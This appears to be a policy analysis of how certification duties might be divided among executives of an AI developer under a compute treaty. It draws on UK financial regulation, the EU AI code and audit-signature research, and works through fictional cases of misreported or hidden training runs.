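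The evaluation also cited a survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an independent body. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This is better evidence because the employees were not reporting to a regulator. But the survey covered more employees by 2019, and there was no comparison with banks outside the regime.

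Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. Senior managers held around 7,850 posts in total, and the PRA received 16 such notifications about them in about four and a half years. The PRA called the number modest. It could mean that senior managers behaved well or that firms were reluctant to report them. Firms had also cut executives' variable pay after nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018, but the data did not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

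The evaluation therefore supports the claim that written responsibilities help a regulator find the right person to question, but it does not establish that they prevent misconduct.

In April 2026 the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* announced plans to simplify the regime, including by removing the yearly fitness certificates from the statute. Several respondents to its consultation had said the certificate was now a formality, and firms with many certified employees described thousands of repetitive assessments. The government also plans to repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators set the requirements. It intends to keep individual accountability for senior managers, though some respondents warned that cutting too many senior posts could leave gaps.

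In October UK regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA estimated could save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). An AI developer that collected a supporting certification from every engineer each quarter would probably also find the process expensive. It would do better to collect certifications only from department heads and the leads of runs above 10^24 FLOP, and to ask them for specific figures.

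### The EU code's division of duties

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides risk duties inside AI developers into four jobs: overseeing how the company manages severe risks, owning those risks, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the whole system works. A board committee might oversee risk management. The heads of research and product would own the risks their work creates, and a chief risk officer who runs neither department would support and monitor them. Internal or outside auditors would provide the assurance.

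artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since August 2026. The code divides up work inside the company but does not require the head of research or the risk officer to certify personally to a government that the work was done.

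Its most useful idea for a treaty is that the person who monitors a risk should not run the activity that creates it. If the head of training and two of their deputies signed a joint certificate, the deputies' signatures would add no independent opinion.

### When more signers help

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. A certificate contains a falsehood, and a careful signer has a 0.4 chance of missing it. If three signers check independently, the chance that all of them miss it is:

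0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

If any one signer can stop the certificate by refusing to sign, it would go out with the falsehood about 6% of the time, compared with 40% for a single signer.

If all three signers read the same ledger and the ledger is wrong, they will probably make the same mistake. If every error that misleads one of them misleads all three, the chance stays at 0.4, and the two extra signatures add no protection.

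Extra signers can also make matters worse. Each may assume that the others have checked properly and give the certificate only a quick look. If this raises each person's chance of missing the falsehood to 0.8, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

If one careful signer would miss 40 percent of false statements, three less careful signers who check independently will catch more, provided each misses less than about 74 percent. That break-even point is the cube root of 0.4, because a false statement gets through only if all three miss it. If each misses more than that, one careful signer is better.

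Most of the benefit of adding signers comes from the second one. If the signers check independently, going from one to two cuts the chance of missing the falsehood from 0.4 to 0.16. A third reduces it to 0.064 and a fourth to about 0.026. But each extra signer might also wrongly refuse to sign an accurate certificate. If each does so 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one needless refusal in a year of four certificates is about 19 per cent with one signer and 46 per cent with three. A government that treated every refusal as a sign of cheating would soon have many false alarms to investigate.

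The law can make the checks more independent by giving each signer a different source of evidence. The head of training and the compute officer could each make one of the two counts of a run's size, without sharing figures. The chief executive could compare the list of runs with the research budget and the results of a decoy-run test.

Even if the compute officer and the head of training rely on independent records, their decisions may not be independent, because both report to the chief executive, who could pressure both at once. A treaty compliance officer protected by the board, or a director elected by outsiders, would add more to a joint certificate than another executive who depends on the chief executive.

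### Whether a name changes conduct

Adding signers also assumes that people work more carefully when their own name is on a document. The best evidence comes from auditing, where a partner at an audit firm leads the check of a company's accounts. Traditionally the report carried only the firm's name, but several countries now require the partner to sign personally.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the first year of this requirement in Britain. They found a fall in abnormal accruals, which are unusually large accounting adjustments that can be a sign of manipulated profits. Companies also became less likely to hit an earnings threshold, which managers are often tempted to reach by adjusting the accounts. Auditors expressed formal reservations about accounts more often and charged more. Comparisons with similar companies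 in the United States and elsewhere in Europe generally supported the view that the signature had improved audits.

The United States chose a weaker rule. Since 31 January 2017, audit firms have had to name the lead partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. The partner still signs only the firm's name on the report. Steven Harris, a member of the board that regulates auditors, had wanted a personal signature and called the form a compromise.

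Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audits became better, faster and more expensive in the first year of the American rule. But comparing one year with the next can't show whether the rule caused the changes. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, therefore compared companies newly affected by the rule with two other groups: companies that had already identified their audit partner at shareholder meetings, and companies whose audit reports came just before the rule took effect. On eight of nine measures of audit quality, the newly affected companies did not improve significantly more than the comparison groups. Their fees rose about 4 per cent relative to the first group but not significantly relative to the second.

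Li worked on both the British study and this one, so the different results are unlikely to reflect a difference in the researchers' outlook. Signing a report may affect people more than having their name on a form that few clients read. But American auditors already faced stricter oversight and a greater risk of lawsuits before the rule, so they may have had less room to improve. The studies can't separate these explanations, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that they looked only at immediate effects.

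Naming people can also make them too cautious. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors became more likely to warn that a client might not survive, but more of their warnings were false alarms. A named signer at an AI developer might similarly report every doubtful job as a possible covered run. For a treaty, that would be tolerable as long as inspectors could still follow up the reports.

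The policy brief *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market* (2018) describes a theoretical model in which naming one audit partner has two opposite effects. The named partner takes more care because a bad audit would damage his or her own reputation. Colleagues have less reason to check the work because the damage no longer spreads to them. Outside monitoring can make up for the lost checking. The same could happen if only one officer signs for an AI developer, since the other executives may decide that the certificate is not their responsibility. Having them sign supporting certifications would again give them a personal reason to care whether it is accurate.

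The audit studies probably overstate what a signature could achieve at an AI developer. An audit partner leads the work and can examine an account more closely if something looks wrong. A chief executive who took more care over the certificate would still need someone else to find a training run missing from it.

### Three failures at the fictional developer

Three failures show how differently the four arrangements can perform.

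In the first case, a team plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then doubles the data midway. The lead forgets to update the report, which still lists 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^25. The job scheduler's records indicate about 6.2 × 10^25, but nobody compares the two figures.

In the second case, the product department rents 5,000 chips on day 30 to serve customers, and the register omits these chips. Over the remaining 60 days, the chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours and cost about $14.4 million. The head of products knows about the chips but has never heard of the register.

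In the third case, the head of training approves an unlisted run on 5,000 chips and tells the team to label it as testing. After 70 days at 40 per cent of peak performance, the run has used about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| | Wrong compute figure | Missing rented cluster | Unlisted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Nobody knew the figure was wrong | The head of products knew of the cluster but not that the register omitted it | The head of training and probably some of the team |
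| Who could have stopped it | Anyone who compared the two counts | Finance or the compute officer, by matching bills to the register | The head of training, or the chief executive or compute officer if they had found out |
| Knowing falsehood with a sole signer | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Knowing falsehood with a backed signer | Nobody | Nobody | The head of training, in a supporting certification |
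| Knowing falsehood in a divided certificate | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless the head of training also signs for completeness |
| Knowing falsehood in a joint certificate | Nobody | Nobody | The head of training |

In the first two failures nobody lied, so nobody committed the offence, whoever signed. The choice of signers could still affect whether the company finds the mistake in time, and supporting certifications work best for that. If the finance chief had to list every payment to a cloud company, the $14.4 million would appear beside a register with nothing in it to explain the spending. The run lead's figure and the scheduler's chip-hours would also be in the same file, though someone would still have to compare them.

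If each officer certifies only part of the report, no one might compare their records. The head of training could sign for the size of a training run while the compute officer, who signs only for the chips, holds a record that contradicts it. Both would have acted in good faith. Under a joint certificate, both would be responsible for the figure, but each could say that the other had seemed satisfied with it. The law should therefore name one person to compare the two records.

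A divided certificate has a worse problem when a run is left off the list. The head of training can truthfully sign the run statement while hiding that run, because every entry on the list is correct. Only the completeness statement would be false.

A joint certificate would put the criminal risk on the head of training, who approved the run, and so would a supporting certification if lying in one were a crime. If the chief executive signed alone, prosecutors pursuing the head of training would have to show that he or she had deliberately used the chief executive to deceive the government. The chief executive could truthfully say that a subordinate had deceived him, as HealthSouth's chief executive claimed.

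The joint certificate, however, would require the compute officer to vouch for research that he or she can't properly assess. A cautious officer might refuse every quarter, and a less cautious one might sign out of habit. Wording such as "to the best of my knowledge" would make signing easier but the signature less informative.

### Who signs for what is missing

The simplest way to split the completeness statement is to have each department head certify that no unlisted covered run or prohibited research took place in that department. The head of training would then have to sign a false statement to hide the run in the example. But the statements cover the whole company only if every chip and researcher is covered by some department's statement.

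When several officers each sign for only part of the computing, some chip-hours can go uncertified. Suppose that, of the fictional developer's 216 million chip-hours, the research department signs for 130 million, the product department for 70 million, and the compute officer for 5 million used in tests and repairs. Nobody has signed for the other 11 million, which is enough for a covered run. Even if every department head is honest, the certificate could fail to account for such a run.

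A map like the British one would help to prevent this. The developer would assign each cluster, including rented ones, to a named signer and update the map whenever a cluster changed hands. Prohibited research may need very few chips, so for that the developer would instead assign each research group, each contractor and each AI agent that can launch experiments to one signer. An agent that worked for several departments would need a single responsible person, because otherwise each department could reasonably assume that another was responsible for the agent's experiments.

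If the law counts all the training behind a finished model, two departments can also complete a covered run together while each head truthfully denies having one. Even a complete map would not reveal this, so someone has to collect records of the smaller runs from every department and add them up by model.

A treaty compliance officer could total the departments' figures and keep a record of who signs for what. But the officer depends on what the departments report and cannot order them to reorganise. The chief executive, who can give those orders, should therefore sign for anything that no one else has signed for.

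The chief executive could certify that every cluster and research group had a named signer, that all of them had signed, that someone had added up the runs by model, and that he or she knew of no covered run missing from the list. An inspector could check the first three claims fairly easily by asking for the map, the signatures and the totals. The fourth is limited to what the chief executive knows because he or she could not honestly certify from personal knowledge that no other covered run took place anywhere in the company. The default would also give the chief executive a personal reason to find an owner for the 11 million chip-hours before day 90.
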